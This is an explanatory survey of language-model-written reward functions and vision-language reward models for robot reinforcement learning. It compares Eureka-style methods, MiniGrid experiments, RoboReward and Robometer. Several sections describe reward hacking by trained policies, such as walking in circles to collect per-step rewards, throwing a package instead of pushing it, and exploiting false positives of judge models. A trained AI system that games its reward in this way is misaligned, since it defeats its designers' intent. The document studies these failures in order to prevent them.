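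A person told GPT-4 that the robot should let go. GPT-4 revised the code but dropped release from the definition of success, so the robot now received 5 for putting the cube in place and another 5 for not holding it. This increased the reward for letting go, but the code's definition of success no longer matched the instruction. The robot now succeeded only some of the time, and GPT-4 revised the code again after a second comment. Such feedback raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100% when GPT-4 started with an example program, but helped less when it started without one.

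This method can catch faults that nobody put into a success measure, as long as someone sees them. When Xie and colleagues asked for a four-legged robot to lie down, it lay on its back, and a viewer asked for it to be the other way up. If it had lain down correctly but strained a joint, the viewer might not have noticed. Their comparison with expert rewards also shows that a shorter specification can look better. In its reward for a door-opening task, GPT-4 left out the expert's last stage, in which the robot steadies the door. The resulting policy learned more easily and outperformed the one trained on the expert's reward, though it finished the task in a slightly different way.

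Language to Rewards (Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives the language model much less freedom. One model fills in a template that describes the desired motion, and a second turns this into settings for reward terms that people have already programmed. The model can't reward walking in circles unless those terms allow it. However, it can still choose the wrong target or weight, and some goals don't fit the terms at all. Xie and colleagues could apply an adapted version to only two of six tasks in one benchmark, because that version treated each object as a single point and couldn't represent the surface of a chair. They also rewrote the experts' rewards as plain sums of terms, without conditions such as "if the robot has gripped the cube". The rewritten rewards still worked for three simple tasks but failed for three harder ones.

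Auto MC-Reward (2024), which Li and colleagues built for the game Minecraft, has three parts, according to Cardenoso and Caarls. One writes the reward code, one reviews and corrects it, and one analyses the agent's attempts and suggests changes. CARD, from Sun and colleagues (2025), pairs a coder with an evaluator that examines recorded attempts. A reviewer can find a bug that the writer missed, but two language models may misunderstand an ambiguous instruction in the same way. The part that examines attempts can also see what the agent did, but this helps only if it looks for the right thing.

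DrEureka, the 2024 successor to Eureka, puts explicit safety instructions in the language model's prompt. According to Lee and colleagues, this made the rewards easier to trust because policies had fewer ways to exploit them. The instructions cover only hazards that someone thought to mention, and the model must still translate them into reward terms with sensible weights.

### Thirteen tasks with and without corrections

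Most of this work tried to improve how language models write reward functions. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, studied the mistakes models make when writing them. They used nine grid worlds from MiniGrid and four continuous-movement tasks, in which simulated arms reach for a target or simulated bodies run or hop. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the rewards, and a standard algorithm, PPO, trained the policies. The language model wrote a single reward function in the one-shot condition. In the iterative condition, it received up to three rounds of feedback after short trial runs, including warnings when certain patterns appeared in the numbers.

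A warning about exploitation appeared when the average shaped reward exceeded 0.5 while the agent succeeded in under 20% of attempts. Another warning appeared when both figures were below 0.1, which might mean that the added rewards were too weak. The prompts also contained a standing list of common mistakes. For the grid worlds and reaching tasks, the main measure was the success rate over the last 100 training attempts, which the reward code couldn't change. Nearly all results are averages over ten runs.

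| Task | No added reward | One-shot | Iterative | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap-S5 | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| DoorKey-5x5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey-8x8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
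| MultiRoom-N6 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5% | 7.4% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| Reacher (arm) | 65.0% | 77.0% | 73.7% | 75.4% |
| FetchReach (arm) | 6.5% | 7.5% | 12.8% | 8.0% |
| HalfCheetah (running, return) | 1,864 | 2,190 | 2,215 | 2,287 |
| Hopper (hopping, return) | 453 | 485 | 472 | 462 |

The large gains were in DoorKey-8x8, where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square, and in KeyCorridor, where it must search for a key. Agents rarely complete these tasks by chance, so without intermediate rewards they have little to learn from. In LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did best without any added reward. In BlockedUnlockPickup and MultiRoom, performance stayed near zero whatever reward the agent received.

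One-shot results for DoorKey-8x8 varied widely around their average, with a standard deviation of 47.3 percentage points across runs. This would be expected if policies trained with some reward functions solved the task almost perfectly and those trained with others hardly at all. To find the cause, Wang and colleagues trained five policies on each of five reward functions. Differences between the functions accounted for 96% of the variation in success (confidence interval 66% to 100%), so the outcome on this task depended mostly on which function the language model happened to write. For KeyCorridor the estimate was 50%, but its interval ran from 0% to 90%.

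### Reward flooding

One reward program for DoorKey-8x8 gave the agent 0.02 for every forward step. The agent accumulated a high total reward but reached the goal in only about 5% of attempts, because it had learned to walk in circles. Wang and colleagues call this *reward flooding*, meaning that small rewards at every step outweigh the reward for completing the task.

The numbers show why circles are attractive. The documentation from the Farama Foundation, which maintains MiniGrid, gives the reward for reaching the goal as

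$$r = 1 - 0.9\,\frac{\text{steps taken}}{\text{step limit}} .$$

The standard limit for DoorKey-8x8 is 640 steps. *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) works through an 18-step solution, which earns $1 - 0.9 \times 18/640 = 0.9747$. An agent that could go forward on all 640 steps would earn $640 \times 0.02 = 12.8$ in rewards for walking. An agent walking in circles must also turn, which earns nothing. In the tightest circle, it alternates between a forward step and a turn, so half its steps earn a reward.

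Discounting reduces the difference. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value that Wang and colleagues used, walking forward for the whole attempt is worth

$$0.02\,\frac{1-0.99^{640}}{1-0.99} \approx 2.00,$$

and the completion reward on the 18th step is worth $0.9747 \times 0.99^{17} \approx 0.82$. The table compares the two strategies, assuming that the same share of steps goes forward in each and that these steps are evenly spread.

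| Share of forward steps | Circle for 640 steps, no discounting | Finish in 18 steps, no discounting | Circle, $\gamma=0.99$ | Finish, $\gamma=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 6.40 | 1.15 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Four fifths | 10.24 | 1.26 | 1.60 | 1.09 |

Without discounting, circling is by far the better choice. Each step of delay reduces the completion reward by $0.9/640$, or about 0.0014, while a forward step adds fourteen times as much, so the best plan is to postpone the goal until the last few steps. With discounting, the tight circle and finishing yield nearly the same reward, and a wider circle with fewer turns is clearly better than finishing. Halving the reward for a forward step to 0.01 would make finishing the better choice in both discounted cases, but not in the undiscounted ones.

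The comparison also leaves out how the agent learns. An untrained agent gets the reward for walking almost at once, but it may need hundreds of attempts to find the key, the door and the goal in the right order. It can therefore settle on walking in circles even when finishing would give slightly more reward. A potential-based bonus would avoid the problem, but Wang and colleagues didn't require the language model to use one.

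This is exploitation, but perhaps not reward hacking in the stricter sense, because true performance did not decline. The agents succeeded in 5% of attempts, compared with an average of 2.3% for agents without added rewards. The loss is clear only when compared with better code from the same model, which raised success to nearly 100%.

The usual fix is to reward each milestone only once. The reward function can record during an attempt that the agent has picked up the key, and give no reward for picking it up again. In one iterative run, the first reward function gave 0.01 per step for holding the key, and the agent succeeded in 29% of attempts during the trial. The next version removed this reward and instead rewarded progress to new parts of the grid, which raised success to 67%. A third version reached 78%, and after a further revision and full training the agent succeeded in 99% of attempts.

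### Misread interfaces

The language model also misinterpreted the simulator's variables. In MiniGrid, action 0 turns the agent left, 1 turns it right and 2 moves it forward, but some programs treated these numbers as directions on the map. Others tried to read information that the simulator wasn't guaranteed to provide. In the drawer task, a program might be written as if the simulator listed drawers from top to bottom when it actually used another order. The reward would then go to the upper drawer, even though the code's comments referred to the middle one.

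Better documentation helped Wang and colleagues avoid some interface errors. When they described every action and variable in the prompt, an automatic check found no undocumented variables or invalid action numbers in the programs they used. The check couldn't show whether the model had chosen the right action number for the purpose, but the result suggests that many interface errors occur because the engineer tells the language model too little about the simulator.

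More information didn't always help. The standard interface included short descriptions of events, such as a door opening. Removing them made little difference in DoorKey-8x8 but raised success in KeyCorridor from 55.2% to 86.8% over five runs. The programs written with event descriptions seemed to rely on overly specific rules, but the results varied too much for five runs to be conclusive.

### Controls that weaken the result

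In KeyCorridor, success rose from 31.2% when the language model had one attempt at the code to 86.7% when it revised the code. Extra training doesn't explain this, since agents with no added reward reached only 12.9% when they had as many attempts as the iterative method used. Further experiments by Wang and colleagues indicate that much of the improvement came from warnings that were only in the iterative prompt, rather than from the model learning from its mistakes.

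When the model was given only its success rate and average reward and asked for an improvement, success fell to 11.5% on KeyCorridor and 68.6% on DoorKey-8x8, so trying again was not enough by itself. When the model also had the standing list of common mistakes, but still no diagnosis of each trial run, the success rates were 70.7% and 87.6%. The full method did better on average, but neither difference was statistically clear. A general warning against rewards at every step may be nearly as useful as a detector that finds them.

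The detector sometimes made results worse. In a small test with three runs per condition, removing its warning about exploitation raised the KeyCorridor result from 71% to 100%. The warning seems to have appeared when an agent was earning intermediate rewards while still learning the task, leading the language model to rewrite a reward function that was working.

In the running and hopping tasks, the detector wrongly reported reward hacking after every trial. These tasks have no test of success, so the software always recorded a success rate of zero, while the average reward for running was around 2,000. The language model responded to the false warnings by removing useful terms from the reward function. With the faulty detector, the hopping agent achieved a return of 525, compared with 882 for an agent with the simulator's default reward and the same total number of attempts. Wang and colleagues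 replaced the detector's test with one that tracked whether returns were rising. This stopped the false warnings, but the new method reached only 472 on hopping, with a shorter final training run.

A fairer comparison gives both conditions the same warnings, first program and full description of the interface, so that only the revisions differ. Wang and colleagues ran this comparison with three language models. Each row below covers ten paired runs.

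| Language model | Task | First program | After revision | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8x8 | 79.2% | 94.6% | +15.4 (−5.5 to 43.8) |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% | −5.6 (−40.3 to 30.5) |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8x8 | 91.1% | 99.9% | +8.8 (−0.3 to 26.7) |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% | +15.7 (3.7 to 29.4) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8x8 | 99.5% | 99.6% | +0.1 (−0.8 to 1.3) |
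| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% | +15.2 (−25.1 to 51.9) |

Five of the six averages rose, but none of the changes was statistically significant after correcting for six comparisons. Even the clearest case, Opus 5 in KeyCorridor, had only four improvements and six ties. The experiment is too small to rule out a benefit from revision, but revision had less to fix when the brief was good and the model was stronger. The first program from Opus 5 already did almost as well in KeyCorridor as the revised programs in the original experiment.

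Searching among several programs also worked well. Choosing the best of three independent programs gave 92.3% in DoorKey-8x8 and 60.1% in KeyCorridor. In another test, Haiku wrote two programs, the system kept the better one, and Haiku then wrote two revisions using only that program's numerical results. This simplified version of Eureka's search averaged 98.4% and 61.7%, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for revision with diagnoses on the same budget, though neither difference was clear.

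The original 86.7% for KeyCorridor also looks high compared with later results. Five smaller sets of runs with the default method averaged 71%, 55%, 53%, 40% and 35%. Each set had only three to five runs, and success rates could range from almost zero to 100% between runs. There is strong evidence that intermediate rewards help in these tasks, but the size of the benefit from automatic correction is uncertain.

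### Rewards that suit one stage of training

Wang and colleagues' method, like Eureka, searches for a reward function that works throughout training. In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) question whether a reward can be judged without considering what the policy can already do. If a robot can't yet reach any handle, a reward for opening the middle drawer and a reward for opening the upper drawer both give it zero, so they look equally good until it learns to open something. A reward for moving towards a handle is more useful at the start, but it may later encourage the robot to hover beside the drawer.

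The RHyVE method copies a partly trained policy, trains each copy briefly on a different candidate reward, and then compares the copies by the same measure of success. On FrankaCabinet, a simulated task for a robot arm and a cabinet, early comparisons were unstable or favoured the reward that gave frequent guidance. Later comparisons consistently favoured the reward closer to the real task.

Wu and colleagues first tested this with three prepared rewards rather than ones written by a language model. Training on the task-like reward from the start gave an average peak success rate of 21.5% over eight runs. Starting with the guiding reward and switching after a short warm-up raised the peak to 38.9%. Doubling the warm-up gave only 23.3%, so most of the benefit depended on when the switch happened. By the end of training, the success rates had fallen to 2.2%, 16.3% and 8.9% respectively. Reporting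 the best checkpoint, as Eureka did, would have hidden this decline.

The researchers then used two collections of reward functions written by language models. In the lightly curated collection, peak success rose from 14.5% with one reward to 20.7% with the short warm-up. In the minimally filtered collection, it rose from 21.1% to 63.9%. Each figure comes from eight runs. When they chose a schedule on some runs and tested it on others, peak success was 29.8% for the lightly curated collection and 80.0% for the minimally filtered one, with only five test runs for each.

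The samples are too small to rank the schedules. Wu and colleagues report reference results for the best adaptive schedule, which a real user couldn't have known in advance. In the minimally filtered collection, this schedule reached only 36.9%, less than half the practical method's result, but it had just two runs, and the practical method may have used different runs. Wu and colleagues conclude that no fixed warm-up suits every collection of rewards. For separately trained components, a reward tested on one policy may therefore work poorly for another policy with a different level of skill, even on the same task.

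### Success that breaks the instruction

A success rate can't reveal exploitation if the success test has the same loophole as the reward. Lee and colleagues measured exploitation more directly by checking whether policies trained on language-model rewards achieved the benchmark's goal in the way the instruction described. In one task, a humanoid had to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it to a target. The benchmark checked whether the package arrived, and Eureka's reward produced a policy that threw the package to the target.

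Their own system, the Reward Design Agent, gives the model that writes the reward evidence from video as well as numbers. GPT-5 divides the instruction into subtasks and writes a reward with a term for each. After training, a vision-language model watches several attempts, scores every subtask and describes what went wrong. The system keeps the reward whose policy has the highest average visual score, and GPT-5 revises both the subtasks and the code. Eureka instead uses the benchmark's success test to choose the best reward.

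In the package task, the extra information revealed a problem that a success rate alone would not have shown. An early policy delivered the package reliably but leaned on it with its torso. The visual report described weak contact with the hands, so GPT-5 changed the code to reward forward movement only when both hands touched the package. Over the revisions, the score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka's policy.

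To compare the systems, Lee and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.1, rate how well five videos of each policy matched the instruction, on a scale from 1 to 5. They converted the ratings to an *alignment rate* between 0 and 1. All the systems received the same instructions, and both reward writers used the same language model and computing budget.

| Tasks | Measure | Reward Design Agent | Eureka |
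|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tabletop tasks | Alignment | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 12 tabletop tasks | Success | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | Alignment | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | Success | 0.42 | 0.52 |

On the humanoid tasks, Eureka succeeded more often but followed the instructions less well. Someone choosing a system to handle a fragile package by success rate alone would have chosen the wrong one. The alignment rate is an average rating and the success rate is a proportion of attempts, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the percentage of successes that involved exploitation. On the tabletop tasks, the gap between the systems was small, perhaps because there are fewer ways to complete a short task while violating its instruction.

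Experiments on two tasks suggest that most of the improvement came from analyzing the videos. Eureka's average alignment on these tasks was 0.31. Continuing each round from the previous best policy raised it to 0.35, and adding the video analysis raised it to 0.82. Dividing the task into subtasks improved alignment only slightly more but increased success from 0.83 to 1.00. Generating one candidate reward per round instead of eight reduced alignment from 0.84 to 0.46 and success from 1.00 to 0.20.

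The subtasks can also conflict. In a basketball task, rewards for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from learning to throw it, much as the cube-stacking robot had learned to hold on to the cube. Lee and colleagues suggest giving the policy the current subtask as an input, so that a reward for one stage needn't interfere with learning the next.

The alignment figures depend on GPT-4.1's judgement of the videos. The humanoid benchmark had no written instructions, so Lee and colleagues wrote them, including the requirement to stay in contact with the package. Their system searches for policies that satisfy one OpenAI model's reading of those instructions, and another OpenAI model then grades the result. If both models miss the same brief loss of contact or mistake a forearm for a hand, the search can favour policies that benefit from the error, and the final score will still look good.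 Ratings by people who hadn't seen the models' verdicts would be a more independent test.

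## Tests of visual reward models on recorded robot videos

A reward program can read each drawer's position from the simulator. A real robot usually has only its cameras, so the reward has to come from a model that scores the video against the instruction. Before training a robot on those scores, researchers can compare them with people's judgements of recorded attempts.

### Similarity between a picture and a sentence

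Early general-purpose visual rewards used CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and captions from the internet. CLIP has one network for images and another for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an *embedding*, and training moves an image's embedding closer to that of its own caption than to those of other captions. To get a reward, a researcher embeds the camera image $v$ and the instruction $\ell$ and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

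$$r(v,\ell) = \frac{f(v)\cdot g(\ell)}{\lVert f(v)\rVert\,\lVert g(\ell)\rVert}$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are the two networks. The reward is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In 2023, Rocamonde and colleagues trained simulated robots using rewards of this kind for single images. RoboCLIP, from the same year, scored whole videos by comparing them with a sentence or one demonstration.

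A caption only has to fit its picture better than other captions do, but a robot can fail an instruction by getting a single detail wrong. Suppose an embedding had three coordinates: one for everything that videos of a robot opening a drawer have in common, one for "middle" and one for "upper". If the instruction to open the middle drawer is $(3,1,0)$ and a video of the robot opening the upper drawer is $(3,0,1)$, their cosine is 9/10. A video of the right drawer would score 1, so when the cosine is the reward, the robot gets 90% of it for opening the wrong drawer. Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates without such neat meanings, but the wrong video still scores high whenever the shared content outweighs the detail.

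Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, looked for this problem in three games: *Montezuma's Revenge*, the survival game Crafter and a long MiniGrid task. They fine-tuned CLIP and a video version of it on expert play. Then they took recordings paired with matching instructions and changed one or the other so that they no longer matched. They played the recording backwards, or put "do not" in front of the instruction. They also joined two subtasks and swapped their order in either the video or the text, or cut one of them out. The similarity scores stayed high after these changes. The order test moved whole subtasks, so it isn't evidence about the order of single words.

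Agents were also trained on these scores. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where it has to fetch a key and leave the room, the agent collected rewards for falling off cliffs. The score in the table rises when an agent completes many different subtasks consistently.

| Added reward | Montezuma's Revenge | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Bonus for seeing something new | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
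| Similarity of the current frame | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Similarity of recent changes | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |

Both similarity rewards did worse than no added reward in MiniGrid and Crafter, and no better in *Montezuma's Revenge*. MiniGrid may be an unfair test for CLIP because its abstract shapes look nothing like photographs. CLIP also missed many real successes there.

### Why a false positive costs more than a missed success

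Huang and colleagues suspected that false positives caused most of the harm, so they built two artificial reward models with known faults to test this. One rewarded the right subgoals but left out a percentage of them. The other rewarded every subgoal but also gave a small one-off reward of 0.1 at a percentage of the places on the map. Agents trained with the second model lost more performance.

The comparison isn't quite even because a map has far more places than subgoals. Adding false rewards to 10% of a map with 400 places creates 40 of them, while removing 10% of the rewards for five subgoals removes half a reward on average. Their theoretical argument is also limited, because it concerns an upper limit on the loss, and a higher limit doesn't necessarily mean a higher loss. It treats the reward as an estimate of what the agent can still earn, and shows that overestimates raise this limit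 while underestimates don't change it.

A simpler reason to expect the asymmetry is that training makes rewarded actions more likely, so a robot rewarded for a mistake tends to repeat it and get rewarded again. When the reward model misses a success, the robot only has to succeed again. If the model misses half of all successes at random, the first reward comes after two successes on average instead of one.

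The gripper from the earlier examples, which holds the middle handle six times in ten and the upper handle nine times in ten, shows how far this goes. Let $m$ be the share of correct openings that the model misses and $f$ the share of upper-drawer openings that it wrongly passes. Reaching for the middle handle earns $0.6(1-m)$ on average and reaching for the upper one earns $0.9f$, so the middle drawer pays better as long as

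$$f < \tfrac23\,(1-m).$$

With no false positives, opening the middle drawer still earns more reward than opening the upper one even if the model misses 99% of successes, although learning would be very slow. With no missed successes, opening the upper drawer earns more once the model counts over two thirds of upper-drawer openings as successes. If the model also misses half of the correct openings, that threshold falls to one third. If it misses successes systematically, for example because the arm always hides the middle drawer from the camera, the robot may never learn the task.

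Huang and colleagues base their remedy on this reasoning. Their reward model gives a reward only once, and only when the similarity clears a high threshold. It also subtracts the share of time steps at which the previous policy cleared that threshold, so a signal that fires all the time earns little reward. For the version that scores the current frame, this raised the MiniGrid result from 12.4 to 37.5, well above the 24.9 for no added reward. In Crafter, however, the result fell from 9.4 to 8.0.

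### Progress, success and comparison

Newer reward models put the video frames and the instruction into a single vision-language model, so the word "middle" can change how the model processes the image. In CLIP, by contrast, the image network never receives the instruction.

Some of these models estimate progress, on a scale from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 5. Training labels are easy to get for a successful demonstration, because a developer can use the fraction of time that has passed, so frame 4 of 8 gets 0.5. This doesn't work for a failed attempt, because a robot that drops a cup halfway through is no closer to finishing at the end. Other models output the probability that the task has succeeded. A third kind takes two recordings and predicts which one shows the better attempt, which lets developers use failed attempts without deciding how much progress each one made.

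A common test of progress models checks whether their scores rise steadily over successful recordings. A model can pass it by learning how far into the recording it is. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, trained a neural network on five successful demonstrations for each of several simulated tasks. On new successful attempts, its scores correlated with time at 0.99. When the researchers mixed successes with partial successes and random movements, the correlation between its ranking and the simulator's was only 0.60. Their method, which expresses progress as a short program, had a slightly lower correlation with time (0.97) but ranked the mixed attempts much better (0.80).

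### Making failures out of successful videos

Failed attempts are therefore important for both training and testing, but robot collections contain few of them. Open X-Embodiment consists of demonstrations, which people usually record when the robot does the task properly. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to create examples of failure from these videos without running a robot.

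They kept the video and changed the instruction. If a robot has put a pepper into a pot, the same recording is a failure at cleaning the pot and a partial success at putting the pepper on a shelf. GPT-5 mini described each video and planned instructions that it would fail to different degrees, a smaller model wrote them out, and GPT-5 mini checked the results. The researchers also cut successful videos short, so that the robot stops before it has finished. Each example has a score for its final state:

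| Score | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | No change that helps with the task |
| 2 | A small change, but not enough |
| 3 | Good progress, with a major requirement or several requirements unmet |
| 4 | Right except for one minor requirement |
| 5 | Everything the instruction asks for |

The dataset also includes recordings from RoboArena, a project in which people try out robot policies and score how far each attempt got. These recordings include many natural failures. The full collection has 54,135 examples, of which 45,072 were used to train two reward models, RoboReward 4B and 8B (with 4 and 8 billion parameters). The benchmark, RoboRewardBench, has 2,831 examples from 14 kinds of robot, with task descriptions that don't occur in the training set. A person confirmed each score in the benchmark.

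The rules for checking the examples conflict on the type of error made in the drawer task. One line lists handling the wrong object as an example of a score of 1, and a later line lists it as an example of a score of 3. A third rule required GPT-5 mini to reject an example if the instruction named a different object from the one in the video. A video of the upper drawer opening, with the instruction "open the middle drawer" and a score of 1, could pass under the first rule and fail under the other two. The procedure may therefore have removed some of the examples that would best teach a model to tell drawers apart.

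### Scores on 2,831 recordings

Lee and colleagues tested 22 models, including their own two. They measured the *mean absolute error*, the average distance between the model's score and the correct one. An error of 1 means the model is off by one level on average. The overall figure gives each of the benchmark's 23 subsets equal weight, so RoboArena has little effect on it despite supplying 1,000 of the examples. The table shows a selection.

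| Model | Overall error | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.887 | 0.973 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B (last place) | 1.607 | 1.443 |

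RoboReward 4B and 8B were trained from the Qwen3-VL models of the same sizes. The extra training reduced overall error by about a fifth for the 4B model and a quarter for the 8B model. On RoboArena the reductions were smaller, about 13% and 9%.

GPT-5 mini's second place may overstate its ability, because the model was used to make the test. The researchers discarded relabelled examples when GPT-5 mini's assessment didn't match the score, and the people who confirmed the rest could see its reasoning. On RoboArena, where people gave the scores, GPT-5 mini did slightly worse than the untrained Qwen3-VL 8B.

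Results also varied a lot between subsets, so someone choosing a reward model for a particular robot can't rely on the overall ranking. RoboReward 8B had an error of 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place videos and 1.39 on videos of a two-armed robot handling a towel. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest error of any model on one Berkeley collection (0.395) but 1.394 on another.

Models with the same average error can also differ greatly in how safe they are to train on. Suppose two models each score 100 attempts. One is off by one level on 60 of them. The other gives a 5 instead of a 1 to 15 attempts in which the robot opened the wrong drawer, and scores the rest correctly. Both have an average error of 0.6.

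The ranking dates from January 2026, and the newest models in it, such as GPT-5.2, came out at the end of 2025, so it can't show how well current models judge robot videos.

To find out which training data mattered, Lee and colleagues trained the 4B model on reduced collections.

| Training data | Overall error | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| No shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
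| No shortened videos and no changed instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |

They conclude that a model that has to work on many robots needs the artificial failures, since RoboArena covers only one robot. That is plausible, but the same procedure also produced the artificial failures in the test. The artificial failures made no difference to the model's results on natural failures from RoboArena.

### From accuracy to learning

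Lee and colleagues used Robomimic, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, to test whether robots learn more from more accurate scores. They trained policies on reward models of varying accuracy, most of them snapshots from different stages of training, and found a correlation of 0.83 between a model's accuracy on held-out recordings and the final success of the policy. The arm handles only one object in each of the three tasks, so the experiment didn't test whether the relationship holds for wrong-object failures. In the same simulator, policies learned faster from a learned progress score than from a learned success-or-failure label, which is why RoboReward uses five levels.

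They then trained a real robot arm on two tasks, putting a toy monkey on a towel and pulling out a drawer. The human judge gave 1 for success and 0 for failure, while the models gave scores from 1 to 5. Each figure comes from 20 attempts after training.

| Source of the reward | Monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
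| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The ranking matches the benchmark's. With 20 attempts, the difference between 80% and 90% on the drawer task is two successes, but the gap between the two models on the monkey task is hard to attribute to chance. The drawer task had only one drawer, so no policy could learn to open the wrong one.

The training method also gave the robot fewer ways to exploit a faulty score than it would have had if its policy could change more freely. The method leaves the original policy unchanged and learns only which random noise to feed into it, so the robot's movements stay within what that policy can already produce.

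Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 made some simple errors. In one attempt, the gripper missed the handle and toppled to the side, leaving the drawer closed, but the model gave the attempt a 5. When asked to describe the video, it wrote that the fingers closed around the handle and the arm pulled. In another attempt, the robot opened the drawer, but the model gave it a 2, and its description ended with the gripper about to take hold. In both cases, the model recognised the objects correctly but was wrong about what happened.

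### Training on comparisons

Robometer, which Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, introduced in March, learns from over a million recordings made with 21 kinds of robot and by people. Many of them are failures with no score attached. The model is about the size of RoboReward 4B and starts from the same Qwen3-VL model. Its training minimises the sum of three errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{prog}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{succ}}$$

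The first term measures how badly the model predicts which of two recordings shows the task done better. The second compares the model's progress estimate for each frame with the label, which for a demonstration is the fraction of time that has passed. The third does the same for the model's estimate of whether the task is complete. For a failed attempt without a score, only the first term applies.

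There are three kinds of paired recordings. Some pairs show a better and a worse attempt at the same task. Others consist of a successful video and a copy in which part of the action runs backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work. The third kind, *instruction negatives*, pairs recordings of two different tasks with the instruction for only one. The model has to prefer the recording that fits the instruction, and the other has a progress label of 0 throughout. In half of these pairs, both recordings come from the same collection, so that the model can't choose between them by recognising the laboratory.

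Instruction negatives, which pair an instruction with a video of a different task, are directly relevant to wrong-object failures, but most pairs are probably easy. For the instruction "open the middle drawer", a video of a robot folding a towel is much easier to rule out than a video of the upper drawer opening. On new recordings, Robometer picked the video that matched the instruction in 97.6% of pairs showing different tasks, and the better attempt in 82.5% of pairs showing the same task.

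Liang and colleagues also tested whether reward models put failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task in the right order. They recorded 976 attempts at three universities, using six robot types (one of them a human hand). Three of the six types were absent from Robometer's training data. They scored the models' orderings with *Kendall's tau*, which is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. If there are no ties, a value of 0.64 means that 82% of pairs are in the right order.

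| Model | Kendall's tau | Error on RoboRewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer, all data | 0.64 | – |
| Robometer, RoboReward's data only | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.47 | 0.67 |

RoboReward 8B is the most accurate model on its own benchmark and the worst of these four at ranking the new recordings. This may be partly because a five-level scale produces many ties, which pull the measure towards zero. But results also depend heavily on who made the recordings and how they measured success. Trained on the same data as RoboReward, Robometer still beat the 4B version on both tests, so its training method explains some of its advantage.

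Training on failed attempts helped most. In a simulated comparison, a version trained only on progress labels from successful recordings had a correlation of 0.96 with time and a Kendall's tau of 0.63. Adding comparisons and failed attempts raised the correlation only to 0.98 but raised the tau to 0.92. Removing the instruction negatives from the full model's training data lowered the tau on the new recordings from 0.64 to 0.56, and removing the reversed videos lowered it to 0.48. Neither figure directly measures wrong-object failures, because the ranking test compares attempts at the same task.

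The evidence about wrong objects comes from training a real arm to move a bowl from a dish rack to a table. The reward model also ended an attempt when it detected success. The arm's success rate rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward 4B. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to RoboReward's false positives. It often gave full marks when the robot had picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. In a two-stage task, putting corn in a pot and then putting the lid on, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and didn't improve with RoboReward. Liang and colleagues used the 4B version because it had ranked attempts slightly better, so the result may not apply to the 8B version that did well in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

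Robometer can't detect whether a grip is firm until the object slips, and its scores depend on how the instruction is worded. For a video of a robot making coffee, its progress estimate stalled or fell when the instruction was just "make coffee", but rose steadily when the instruction listed the steps. A planner that writes short subgoals could therefore lower the controller's reward for good work.

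### A stricter threshold

Developers can also reduce false positives without a better model, by requiring the model to be more confident before they accept an attempt as successful. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) train robot policies partly on videos that a neural network generates, and use a vision-language model to select the successful ones. They first trained the vision-language model on real attempts, then compared its answers on 40 attempts with their own labels. When it answered yes or no, it found 15 of the 22 successes and wrongly passed 8 of the 18 failures.

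About a third of the attempts the reward model accepted were failures, and the proportion would be higher for a less skilled robot. Before the extra training, the robot in this experiment successfully drew a circle on a whiteboard in 22% of attempts. At the same error rates, 70% of the accepted drawings would be failures. The sample is small, so the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from a quarter to two thirds.

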